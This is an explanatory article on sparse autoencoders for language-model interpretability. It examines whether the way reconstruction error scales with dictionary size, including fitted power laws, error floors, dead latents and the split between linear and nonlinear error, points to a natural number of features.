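# Does the scaling of sparse dictionary loss imply a natural number of features in a language model?

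## What is a sparse dictionary, and what would count as a natural number of features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each internal state as a short sum of entries from a large learned list, the dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network through parts a person can understand one at a time, treat the dictionary entries as candidates for those parts. They choose the dictionary's length before training starts. Published dictionaries range from a few hundred entries to tens of millions, and reconstruction error falls as they grow, roughly along a power law. Researchers dispute whether that curve, or the entries found along it, points to a definite number of features inside the model.

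### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), passing each one through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, a token's state is a list of d numbers called the activation vector, where d is commonly in the hundreds or thousands. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, but interpreting the model neuron by neuron works badly because a neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

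The alternative is to look for directions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature (a unit of information such as "this text is in French") has its own direction in the d-dimensional space. The activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen".

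A network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, so the directions for more than d features cannot all be perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a small network trained to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces have room for many more features, because the number of directions that are almost perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with d.

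Superposition causes interference between features. The recent survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three feature directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, then reading along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the input exactly. If all three features are active at equal strength, the directions cancel and the vector is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no active features. Superposition therefore depends on features being active rarely enough that such collisions seldom happen.

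Neither the width of a layer nor the number of features in the data fixes how many features the layer represents. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate phase in which a toy network represents more features than it has dimensions but still drops some of the features in the data. Even when the feature directions are known, the count depends on the decoder used to read them. In another example from Shi and colleagues, two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. A decoder that zeroes negative values recovers both almost perfectly once they are rare, while the best linear decoder never explains more than half the variance of either.

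### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, then finding the directions is a problem that mathematicians know as dictionary learning, and the SAE is a cheap approximate method for it. An encoder turns the activation vector x into n numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers back into a vector x̂ of the original length:

z = σ(Ex + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are learned matrices, c and b are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the n numbers to zero. Each column of D is a direction, usually of length one. A latent is a column together with the number the encoder computes for it. The dictionary size n is the number of latents. The sparsity k, also written L0, is the number of latents with a nonzero value on one input, either fixed in advance or averaged over many inputs. Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂.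 *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same two equations.

A small example has three dimensions and six latents. Latents 1 (French text) and 2 (computer code) point along (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). Latents 3 (verse) and 4 (legal language) point along (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). Latents 5 (questions) and 6 (dates) point along (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). A French contract produces the activation x = (3, −2, 0.5). The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, which gives 3, −3, −2, 2, 0.5 and −0.5. It keeps only the two largest values, 3 for latent 1 and 2 for latent 4. The decoder multiplies those latents' directions by their values and adds the results: 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, −1, 0) = (3, −2, 0). The squared error is 0.5², or 0.25.

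That figure means little without a scale. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) computes a normalised error by dividing the mean squared error by the error of always predicting the average activation. If the average activation in the example is zero, the baseline for this input is 9 + 4 + 0.25 = 13.25, and the normalised error is about 0.019. In practice, researchers average both errors over many inputs before dividing. Other papers use different baselines or none, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

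Researchers enforce sparsity in three main ways, and the example shows how they differ.

| Rule | How it works | Active latents | Rebuilt vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 1 | Adds λ times the sum of all latent values to the loss | 2.5 and 1.5 | (2.5, −1.5, 0) | 0.75 |
| TopK, k = 2 | Keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest | 3 and 2 | (3, −2, 0) | 0.25 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | Zeroes values below a threshold and leaves the others alone | 3 and 2 | (3, −2, 0) | 0.25 |

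The L1 penalty depends on the size of each value, not only on whether it is nonzero, so it shrinks every active latent and triples the error here. It also needs the columns of D to have a fixed length, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the columns. TopK avoids the shrinkage and sets k exactly, but it gives a simple input as many latents as a complicated one. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU version, in which each latent learns its own threshold and the loss adds the same penalty for each active latent, whatever its size. An input with three strong components would then get three latents.

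For a given n, a sparser code is normally less accurate, so errors can be compared across dictionary sizes only at equal k. An L1 penalty does not guarantee equal k. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the small language model GPT-2 with one fixed penalty, and the average number of active latents rose from 35.2 to 43.9 as n went from 768 to 12,288. Some of the improvement in the larger dictionaries may therefore come from using more latents per input.

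### Latents are not features

The example has six latents because its dictionary size was set to six. A feature, by contrast, is supposed to belong to the language model, whether or not anyone trains an SAE on it. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) makes the same distinction, defining a feature as a concept that the model operates on and a latent as a learned direction that may encode one. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to mistake the number of latents a researcher chose for a number of features found in the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), for instance, the dictionary size is the activation dimension multiplied by a ratio that the researcher picks.

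A dictionary can have many unused latents and still lack latents for some of the model's features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained a dictionary of about 34 million latents on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Roughly 65% of them were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. The model could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. They concluded that the model contained many more features than they had found, though a missing latent is weak evidence that the dictionary has missed a feature, since several broader latents can jointly pick out one borough.

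An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately without its latents matching features. Gao and colleagues note that with infinitely many latents and k = 1, an SAE can spread its latents densely through the whole space and reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the result has no structure. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim research report from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes experiments on artificial activations built from directions the researchers had chosen. When the L1 penalty was too weak, the SAEs reached low reconstruction error but failed to recover those directions.

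The word "feature" also has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. If a feature is any function of the input, there are infinitely many, including useless mixtures such as "cat plus car". If a feature is a property that people can understand, the count depends on people and leaves out anything the model has learned that people have not. They preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this was slightly circular. This definition allows a definite count, but the count depends on a larger network that nobody has trained.

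### Three tests

A number of features would be natural if it came from the model's activations and not from the researcher's budget. Three sorts of evidence could support such a number:

- *Saturation*: with k held fixed, the error stops falling at some dictionary size.
- *Stability*: beyond some size the contents stop changing, so that a larger dictionary, or a second training run, returns the same latents.
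- *Optimum*: a stated cost, which counts the dictionary's size as well as its errors, is lowest at some size.

In a weaker form of stability, the old latents persist while new ones keep appearing. The Conjecture report justifies the stability test by arguing that a learned dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so agreement between separately trained dictionaries is a sign that both are right.

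Saturation can hold while stability fails. Suppose a model's activations spread evenly over a flat disc, with no direction more common than any other. Four latents, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, rebuild every point exactly with at most two active, so adding more latents cannot reduce the error. But rotating the axes by any angle gives four latents that work equally well. Nothing makes two training runs find the same four, and we can't infer what the model represents from the fact that four are enough.

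The reverse happens with a long list of separate items. Suppose each input contains one person's name, and the i-th most common name appears in 1/(i(i+1)) of the inputs. The SAE may use one latent per input. An input whose name has no latent adds one unit of error, and other inputs add none. The best dictionary of n latents covers the n most common names, and its average error is 1/(n+1), which is 0.1 with 9 latents, 0.01 with 99 and 0.001 with 999. Each larger dictionary keeps everything in the smaller ones, so the weaker form of stability holds, but the error never stops falling. If we add a penalty of 0.0001 per latent, the total, 1/(n+1) + 0.0001n, is lowest at n = 99. With a penalty of 0.000001, it is lowest at n = 999. The optimum moves even though the model is the same, so an optimum is evidence of a natural number only if there is some independent reason for the size of the penalty.

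### The conjecture of 2023

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on their layer of 512 neurons. Broad latents in the small dictionaries were replaced by several narrower ones in the large dictionaries, which they called feature splitting. They conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features that dictionary learning would return" if the dictionary had unlimited size. On this view, the contents of a dictionary are not arbitrary, because even a small dictionary represents the "true features", only more coarsely. They concluded that picking the correct number of features matters less than it might seem, since a dictionary that is too small still gives a usable summary.

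The conjecture is less definite than its later reputation suggests, since it neither gives a number nor requires the ideal set to be finite. The same paper mentions a "finite, discrete set" in a strong version of the superposition hypothesis, but there the researchers call themselves agnostic about whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description. Unlimited size also cannot be the whole condition, because the structureless dictionary reconstructs everything with k = 1. A testable version has to specify how sparse the code should be and claim that, at that sparsity, some finite dictionary is complete and settled.

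Leask and colleagues restated the hope for a natural number of features as a search for canonical units, which would be unique, complete and atomic. Completeness corresponds closely to saturation, and uniqueness to stability. Atomicity means that no unit divides into smaller ones, which can't be checked by counting the units. They concluded from experiments on GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 2 2B that no single dictionary size produces units with all three properties.

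In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend a more exact version of the opposite view. They postulate an unknown number M of atomic features, far larger than d, and assume that each activation is a sum of at most K of them. Under further conditions on the data, and with sparsity set appropriately, they prove that a dictionary smaller than M approximately recovers the most common features, and that a larger one also recovers less common ones. If they are right, a natural number exists, but researchers could see latents persist from one dictionary size to the next long before they could estimate M from the error, even roughly.

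## How does reconstruction error fall as the dictionary grows?

Reconstruction error falls slowly as a dictionary gains latents. In the best-documented case, halving the part of the error that depends on dictionary size takes about 71 times as many latents. That figure follows from a formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to SAEs for GPT-4 in 2024, and researchers still compare their results with it. The formula describes one layer of one model, and several things besides the number of features can change its slope.

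### The formula fitted to GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with many combinations of n and k. They then fitted a single formula to the normalised error:

L(n, k) = exp(α₀ + βₖ ln k + βₙ ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

| Coefficient | Fitted value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| α₀ | −0.50 | Sets the height of the first term |
| βₖ | 0.26 | Raises the first term as k grows, though γ outweighs it in practice |
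| βₙ | −0.017 | Lowers the first term as n grows, at the same rate for every k |
| γ | −0.042 | Makes extra latents more useful when more of them can be active |
| ζ | −1.32 | Sets the height of the second term |
| η | −0.085 | Lowers the second term slightly as k grows |

The first exponential is the reducible error, the part that shrinks as n grows. The second is the floor, which depends on k but not on n. Collecting the powers of n in the first exponential gives an ordinary power law:

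reducible error = 0.607 × k^0.26 × n^(−α), where α = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

More active latents reduce the error in any dictionary of practical size, even though βₖ is positive. The γ term is proportional to both ln n and ln k, and it outweighs the βₖ term once n passes about 490, which is smaller than any dictionary in practical use.

With k = 32, ln k is 3.466, so the width exponent α is about 0.163 and the reducible error is 1.49 × n^(−0.163). That comes to 0.157 for a dictionary of 1 million latents (2^20) and 0.100 for one of 16 million (2^24), so sixteen times as many latents remove about 36% of the reducible error. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.1626), or about 71, times as many. The same calculation for other values of k gives:

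| k | Width exponent α | Reducible error, 1 million latents | Reducible error, 16 million latents | Growth in n that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.133 | 0.196 | 0.135 | 180 times |
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.157 | 0.100 | 71 times |
| 64 | 0.192 | 0.125 | 0.074 | 37 times |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.100 | 0.054 | 23 times |

A dictionary of 1 million latents with 128 active has the same reducible error as one of 16 million with 32 active. Any claim about how many latents are needed for a model is therefore incomplete without k, the number of active latents.

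The values for 16 million latents are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE of that size on 40 billion tokens, but they ran out of compute before its error converged and left it out of the series used to fit the formula. All the GPT-4 SAEs were trained on the residual stream (the running state that each layer reads and adds to) five-sixths of the way through the model, using stretches of text only 64 tokens long. The exponent also depends partly on the type of SAE. With about 128 active latents, error fell more steeply with n for TopK SAEs than for SAEs with an L1 penalty trained on the same language model.

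### Why a power law contains no special size

Under a power law, multiplying n by c multiplies the error by c^(−α), whatever the starting value of n. With k = 32, each doubling removes 10.7% of the reducible error, whether from 1,000 latents to 2,000 or from 16 million to 32 million. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line, with no bend at any particular dictionary size.

The power law has no constant that marks a particular dictionary size. Its prefactor, 1.49 at k = 32, only sets the height of the curve. Some other curves do contain a special size. Suppose a model had exactly 5 million features, all equally common and equally strong, with one active at a time, and each new latent captured one of them. The error would then fall in a straight line on linear axes and reach zero at 5 million latents.

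Researchers can still use the formula to calculate a definite dictionary size if they choose a target for reducible error, but the size then depends on that target. At k = 32, a reducible error of 0.1 takes about 17 million latents, and 0.05 takes about 1.2 billion.

The saturation test therefore shows no natural number of features in the reducible term, at least over the dictionary sizes the researchers trained, but it can't rule out a larger number. If the list of features were very long but finite, the curve could stay straight until near the end of the list and only then bend, so a fit to the straight part wouldn't predict the bend.

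### Where the formula stops working

Gao and colleagues restrict the formula to small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the activation dimension d. If d latents can be active at once, 2d latents are enough to reconstruct every activation exactly, just as four latents were enough for the flat disc.

This happened in GPT-2 small, where d is 768. Latents that fire on a large share of inputs began to appear at around k = 256 and were common at k = 512. At k = 512 the error also became much less sensitive to n. The SAE had probably stopped learning rare features and instead learned something close to the principal components, the few hundred directions along which activations vary most. Removing a single latent then had more diffuse effects on the model's output.

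At k = 512, the curve flattens because the code has nearly as many active numbers as the activation has dimensions (d), and the dictionary size at which it flattens reflects d. A flat curve is evidence about features only if k is far below d.

### Training to convergence and training to a budget

An SAE's error depends on how long it trains, so every curve of error against n needs a rule for when to stop. One rule is to train each dictionary until its error settles to within a small tolerance, which gives the best reconstruction the training method can reach with n latents, however much compute that takes. The other is to fix the compute and look for the combination of dictionary size and training length that gives the lowest error, even if the error is still falling when training ends. Developers of large language models commonly use the second rule.

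Gao and colleagues tried both. Under the budget rule, error followed a power law in compute, except for the smallest SAEs. They called this way of training SAEs "arguably unprincipled", because people use an SAE for its latents and seldom need the reconstructions, whereas they use a language model for the predictions that its loss measures. A larger dictionary also has an easier task, because each active latent carries more information. Picking one latent out of 2^20 takes 20 bits, and picking one out of 2^24 takes 24. Some of the fall in error comes from these extra bits. The joint formula describes SAEs trained to convergence, so it doesn't depend on a compute budget, but larger dictionaries still have the extra bits.

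The number of tokens needed to train a dictionary to convergence grew roughly as n^0.65 for GPT-4 and n^0.6 for GPT-2 small. If compute is proportional to latents times tokens, the 71-fold increase in n that halves the reducible error at k = 32 takes about 1,100 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues also point out that the n^0.65 trend must eventually break, because the number of tokens per latent would otherwise approach zero as n grows.

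Researchers at Anthropic used the budget rule. *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a sweep over dictionary sizes and training lengths on a four-layer language model, and Templeton and colleagues did the same on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In both cases the loss was the squared error plus five times an L1 penalty, so k could vary and the curves are not comparable with those for GPT-4. On Claude 3 Sonnet, the lowest loss for a given budget fell approximately as a power law in compute. The number of latents that achieved this loss also grew approximately as a power law, somewhat faster than the number of training steps did.

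Each compute budget has an optimal dictionary size, but that size changes with the budget, much as the optimum in the example of names changed with the penalty. Suppose the error is 1/√n + 1/√s, where n is the number of latents and s is the number of training steps, and the budget fixes the product n × s. The error is lowest when n and s are equal, so a budget of 10^8 gives an optimum of 10,000 latents, and a budget of 10^12 gives 1 million.

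The loss may also be too flat near the optimum to identify one best dictionary size. Anthropic reported cases in which training half as many latents for twice as long changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1%, while the average number of active latents fell by 30%.

### Larger models and text embeddings

If the curves reflected how many features a model has, a more capable model should need a larger dictionary. Gao and colleagues found this when they trained SAEs with k = 32 on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup but differed in size. The larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as n grew.

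Larger models may have more features, but this result doesn't establish that, because they may also have more features active at once, in which case holding k at 32 leaves more of each activation out. How many times more latents a larger model needs also depends on how much error the researcher will accept, because the exponents differ between models. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.26. If that figure is comparable with GPT-4's 0.163, although they come from separate fits, halving the reducible error takes about 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 small and about 70 times as many for GPT-4. The ratio between the two dictionary sizes therefore grows about fivefold with every halving.

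Similar exponents appear for text embeddings, which are single vectors that each summarise a whole passage. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers. For each k from 16 to 128, they fitted a power law without a floor, and the exponents were between 0.12 and 0.18. The exponent rose with k throughout for machine learning, but for astrophysics it rose from 0.12 to 0.15 and then fell to 0.13 at k = 128.

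These fits are weaker evidence for a power law than they appear. The five dictionary sizes span only a factor of four, from 3,072 to 12,288, and many smooth curves look like power laws over a range that short. In one astrophysics series, the error rose from 0.1033 to 0.1048 when n increased from 4,608 to 6,144. Every SAE also trained for about 13,200 steps, so the larger ones may have been further from convergence. The results do show that slow, smooth improvement also occurs outside GPT-4, and even outside the internal layers of a language model.

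### Sweeps since 2024

Researchers have since published far more SAEs, but few collections include dictionaries that differ only in size. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen language model team, covers seven models. Each of the five dense models (those that use all their parameters on every token) has a single dictionary size, 16 times the activation dimension. The other two models have two sizes each, but the dictionaries with 32,000 latents use k = 50 and those with 128,000 use k = 100, so either change could cause a difference in error.

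*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers a better range of dictionary sizes, using JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 to 1 million latents. Four sizes were trained at each of four layers in each of Google's Gemma 3 models. Wider SAEs reconstructed the activations better, with little effect on how interpretable the latents were. The paper plots error against sparsity, though, and doesn't fit a law relating error to dictionary size n. The usage notes for one of the models, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, generally recommend sizes of 64,000 and 256,000, but don't connect this recommendation to any count of features.

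*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of the formula. It fitted power laws to 844 SAEs from the older Gemma Scope collection, for Gemma 2. Most layers had two dictionary sizes, and a few had up to seven. The error measure divides each token's squared error by the squared length of its activation and drops the highest and lowest 5% of values. Five-sixths of the way through the models, the depth Gao and colleagues used, the exponent at k = 50 was within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value of 0.181.

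The exponents match less closely than they appear to, because the GPT-4 exponent describes only the reducible error, while Zaher and colleagues fitted the whole error. They had too few dictionary sizes at most layers to estimate a floor. Under the GPT-4 formula, the whole error at k = 50 would fall with an effective exponent of only about 0.10 as the dictionary grows from 16,000 to 65,000 latents. Error falls slowly and smoothly in both collections, but the results don't establish a shared exponent.

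The dictionaries were trained on different numbers of tokens, which adds to the uncertainty. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with 32,000 to 524,000 on 8 billion, and those with 1 million on 16 billion. If the n^0.65 rule for GPT-4 applied here, the largest dictionaries, which are 64 times the size of the smallest, would need about 15 times as many tokens, but they got four times as many. The smallest dictionaries may have been trained on more tokens than they needed, in which case the difference does not matter. If they were not, the largest ones stopped training before reaching their lowest error, and the measured curve is flatter than the true one. Zaher and colleagues therefore present their results as describing these particular SAEs, not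 SAEs trained to convergence.

The baseline can also distort the numbers. In some models, a few very large activations, nearly all along one direction, account for most of the variance, and an SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If dictionaries of every size capture the dominant direction equally well, all the normalised errors shrink by the same factor and the exponent doesn't change. Exponents are therefore safer to compare across models than error levels.

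### Dead latents

Dead latents look like a more direct test. If a model had a fixed number of features, any latents beyond that number might go unused, and the share of dead latents would then rise once n exceeded it.

The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet seem to fit this description:

| SAE | Latents | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
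| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 | 16.8 million | 7% | 15.6 million |

Some researchers read dead latents this way. *Med-SegLens* (2026) studied SAEs on models that outline structures in medical images. The largest dictionaries had many more dead latents, which the researchers took as a sign of over-parameterisation, and they preferred an intermediate size.

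For Claude 3 Sonnet, however, the number of live latents kept rising, and more than quadrupled between the second dictionary and the third. If the model had only around 3 million features, the largest dictionary should not have had nearly 12 million live latents.

Training better explains the dead latents. Ordinary training adjusts a latent only on inputs where it fires, so a latent that stops firing usually stays dead. To counter this, Gao and colleagues initialized each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. They also added an auxiliary loss that trains a few hundred dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, so that the dead latents can start firing again.

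The comparison between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet is not controlled, because the models, layers and sparsity rules all differ. Gao and colleagues ran a more controlled test on GPT-2 small, keeping the model, the dictionary size (2 million latents) and k the same and changing only the remedies for dead latents. Without the remedies, up to 90% of the latents died. With either remedy or both, the number of dead latents spiked early in training and then generally fell. The model's features were the same in every run, so the number of dead latents can't have measured how many there were. Templeton and colleagues also expected better training to reduce the share of dead latents.

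The 10-million-token cutoff that both teams used can also miss rare features. A latent that correctly detects something found once in every 100 million tokens would not activate in about 90% of samples that size.

A low share of dead latents doesn't show that the features exist either, because the auxiliary loss trains idle latents to reconstruct whatever error remains, whether or not that error contains features. Shi and colleagues similarly say that the 7% figure measures how much of the dictionary is in use, and that matching the live latents to features of the model takes further evidence.

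Dead latents can also make error fall more slowly as the dictionary grows. Suppose the reducible error falls with an exponent of 0.163 in the number of live latents, and dead ones contribute nothing. With the shares of dead latents seen on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 32-fold increase in dictionary size yields only 11 times as many live latents. A researcher who plotted error against the full dictionary size would measure an exponent of about 0.11 and might conclude that the model had few features left to find.

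## Do the error curves level off, and what is left when they do?

In the formula fitted to GPT-4, the error curves level off. As the dictionary grows, the reducible error shrinks towards zero and the total approaches the floor, which at k = 32 is about 20% of the baseline error. The floor is a constant in a fitted equation, and nobody has trained a dictionary large enough to reach it. A natural number of features would produce a similar levelling off, but the evidence on the floor's causes points more to noise, the limit on active latents and curved structure than to a completed list of features.

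### Why the formula has a constant

Gao and colleagues added a constant floor to their scaling laws because it substantially improved the fits, both for SAEs trained to convergence and for SAEs trained to a compute budget. They had not expected to need one. Scaling laws for language models have a floor because text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model can't guess every next token. An SAE, by contrast, only has to reproduce the vector it receives, and an unlimited dictionary could do so even at k = 1 by covering the whole space densely with latents.

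The covering argument means the floor can't be a true limit. At k = 1, the joint formula gives a floor of exp(−1.32), or 0.267, but covering the space with enough latents brings the error arbitrarily close to zero. The same holds at larger k, because allowing more active latents can't worsen the best possible reconstruction.

Even so, getting below the floor may be impossible in practice. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, and halving the gaps between neighbouring directions in that space takes roughly 2^767 times as many latents. Error could be falling towards zero and still appear flat at every dictionary size researchers will ever train.

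Gao and colleagues tentatively suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that error falls more slowly on the less structured ones. Pure noise would be the extreme case. They tested this by training SAEs with k = 32 on random 768-dimensional Gaussian vectors. Error fell as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) on GPT-2 small. Increasing n sixteenfold therefore removes about 51% of the error on GPT-2 small but only 10% of the error on noise. Halving the error on noise takes about 34 million times as many latents.

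If activations were part structure and part noise, the error on the noise would change so little over a typical sweep that a fitted constant would account for most of it. The experiment shows that noise could produce an apparent floor, but not that GPT-4's activations contain noise, since anything else that sparse codes handle badly could have the same effect.

The floor also depends on which SAEs go into the fit. For SAEs trained to a compute budget, Gao and colleagues fitted an error of 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084), where C is compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining. With an unlimited budget, this error would fall to 0.09, and SAEs trained to convergence should reach the same floor. But the joint formula for converged SAEs gives floors between 0.18 and 0.21 for k from 16 to 128 and reaches 0.09 only at a k of about 360,000, so at least one of the two extrapolations must be wrong.

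### The size at which the floor takes over

At k = 32 the floor is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.466), or 0.199. For a dictionary with 16 million latents, the formula predicts a reducible error of 0.100 and therefore a total error of 0.299, two-thirds of which is the floor.

The floor gives the curve something that a pure power law lacks, a particular size. This is the crossover, the n at which the reducible error has fallen to the level of the floor. Below it, most of the error is of the kind that more latents remove, and above it most is not. At k = 32, setting 1.494 × n^(−0.1626) equal to 0.199 gives about 240,000 latents. Other values of k give other sizes:

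| k | Floor | Floor's share of the error at 16 million latents | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.211 | 61% | 600,000 latents |
| 32 | 0.199 | 67% | 240,000 latents |
| 64 | 0.188 | 72% | 130,000 latents |
| 128 | 0.177 | 76% | 80,000 latents |

The crossover can't be a count of the model's features, because the model is the same in every row and the crossover is more than seven times smaller with 128 active latents than with 16.

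The crossover is the number of latents at which the reducible error equals the floor, so a change in either one moves it. If half the floor at k = 32 turned out to be noise and were subtracted, the model's features would be the same, but the reducible error would have to halve again to match the new floor. That would take 71 times as many latents, which would move the crossover from 240,000 to about 17 million. Even the rounding of the published coefficients allows any crossover from about 170,000 to 350,000 at k = 32.

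### Splitting the error that remains

If the floor consisted of features too rare for any dictionary so far to learn, a large enough dictionary would remove it. To try to distinguish missing features from other kinds of error, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how well a single matrix applied to x could predict the error vector, x − x̂. The part the matrix predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error.

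The French contract with activation (3, −2, 0.5) shows why this split is informative. If the dictionary had no latents for questions and dates, the two that point along the third axis, the error on every input would be the third coordinate, which a matrix can compute exactly from x. With those latents restored and k still at 2, the error on the contract is the same, but on an input such as (0.5, −2, 3) the SAE drops the first coordinate instead. No matrix can drop whichever coordinate is smallest in magnitude. Missing features therefore tend to leave linear error, while the limit on active latents can leave nonlinear error even when the dictionary contains every feature.

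Engels and colleagues applied the test to the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 and a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted each matrix on 150,000 activations and scored it on another 97,000. The matrices predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, and the share fell as n or k grew.

Their most detailed results come from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which has dictionaries of seven sizes, from 16,000 to 1 million latents. With about 60 latents active, the nonlinear error stayed near 0.122 of the activation variance at every size. The total error followed 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317), according to the curve that Engels and colleagues plotted. Those two fits divide the error as follows:

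| Part of the error | 16,000 latents | 1 million latents | Unlimited latents, if the fits hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Linear, constant | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Linear, shrinking | 0.125 | 0.033 | 0 |
| Total | 0.311 | 0.219 | 0.186 |

Engels and colleagues attribute the shrinking part to features the dictionary has not yet learned. They suggest that the constant linear part comes from dense structure, meaning noise or anything else that spreads over too many dimensions for a sparse code to capture. They attribute most of the nonlinear part to inaccuracies the SAE introduces when it estimates the features it has learned.

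On this reading, missing features account for only about 15% of the largest dictionary's error. This figure measures how much variance those features carry, but it doesn't limit how many there are, because a very large number of rare features could together carry only 3% of the variance.

The crossover for this layer is about 4,700 latents, which is smaller than the smallest dictionary in the fit, and the reducible error kept falling as n increased another two hundredfold. At k = 60, the GPT-4 formula gives almost the same floor (0.189) but a crossover of about 135,000 latents. The different baselines can't explain the difference in crossover, because they rescale the floor and the reducible error by the same factor.

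### How well the split holds up

Engels and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of error differ by training a new SAE on each, using the error from one dictionary of 16,000 latents. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, against 54% for the one trained on linear error. Its latents were also about five percentage points less interpretable, as judged by how well a language model could predict from a short description where each latent would fire. Both differences are consistent with nonlinear error containing fewer unlearned features, but they are small. They would probably be larger if one kind of error consisted of features and the other of something else entirely.

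The nonlinear error also affects the language model's predictions. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved those predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that searches for a good set of active latents for each input. This reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. Raising k, the limit on active latents, did reduce the nonlinear error. Together these results suggest that much of the nonlinear error comes from this limit, or from structure that no small set of latents fits well, and less from the encoder selecting the wrong latents.

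Small and large dictionaries also had high error on the same tokens. Multiplying a small dictionary's error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger dictionary's error on that token well. If each new latent eliminated the error on the few tokens that contained its feature, the pattern of errors across tokens should change more as n grows, although a large part of the error that does not change with n would hide such changes.

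The split gave mixed results on data where the right answer is known. In one check, the researchers treated an SAE's own reconstructions as activations, since these are sparse sums of known directions, and added known amounts of noise. Their estimate of the dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the input, and their estimate of the SAE's own inaccuracies had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the output. In another check, they used sparse sums of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. The method failed there because, even with no noise, the part that should have stayed constant changed as they removed features. They point to other work suggesting that random directions are a poor imitation of real activations. Still, because the method fails on such a simple case of superposition, it can't establish how much of a real model's error comes from missing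 features.

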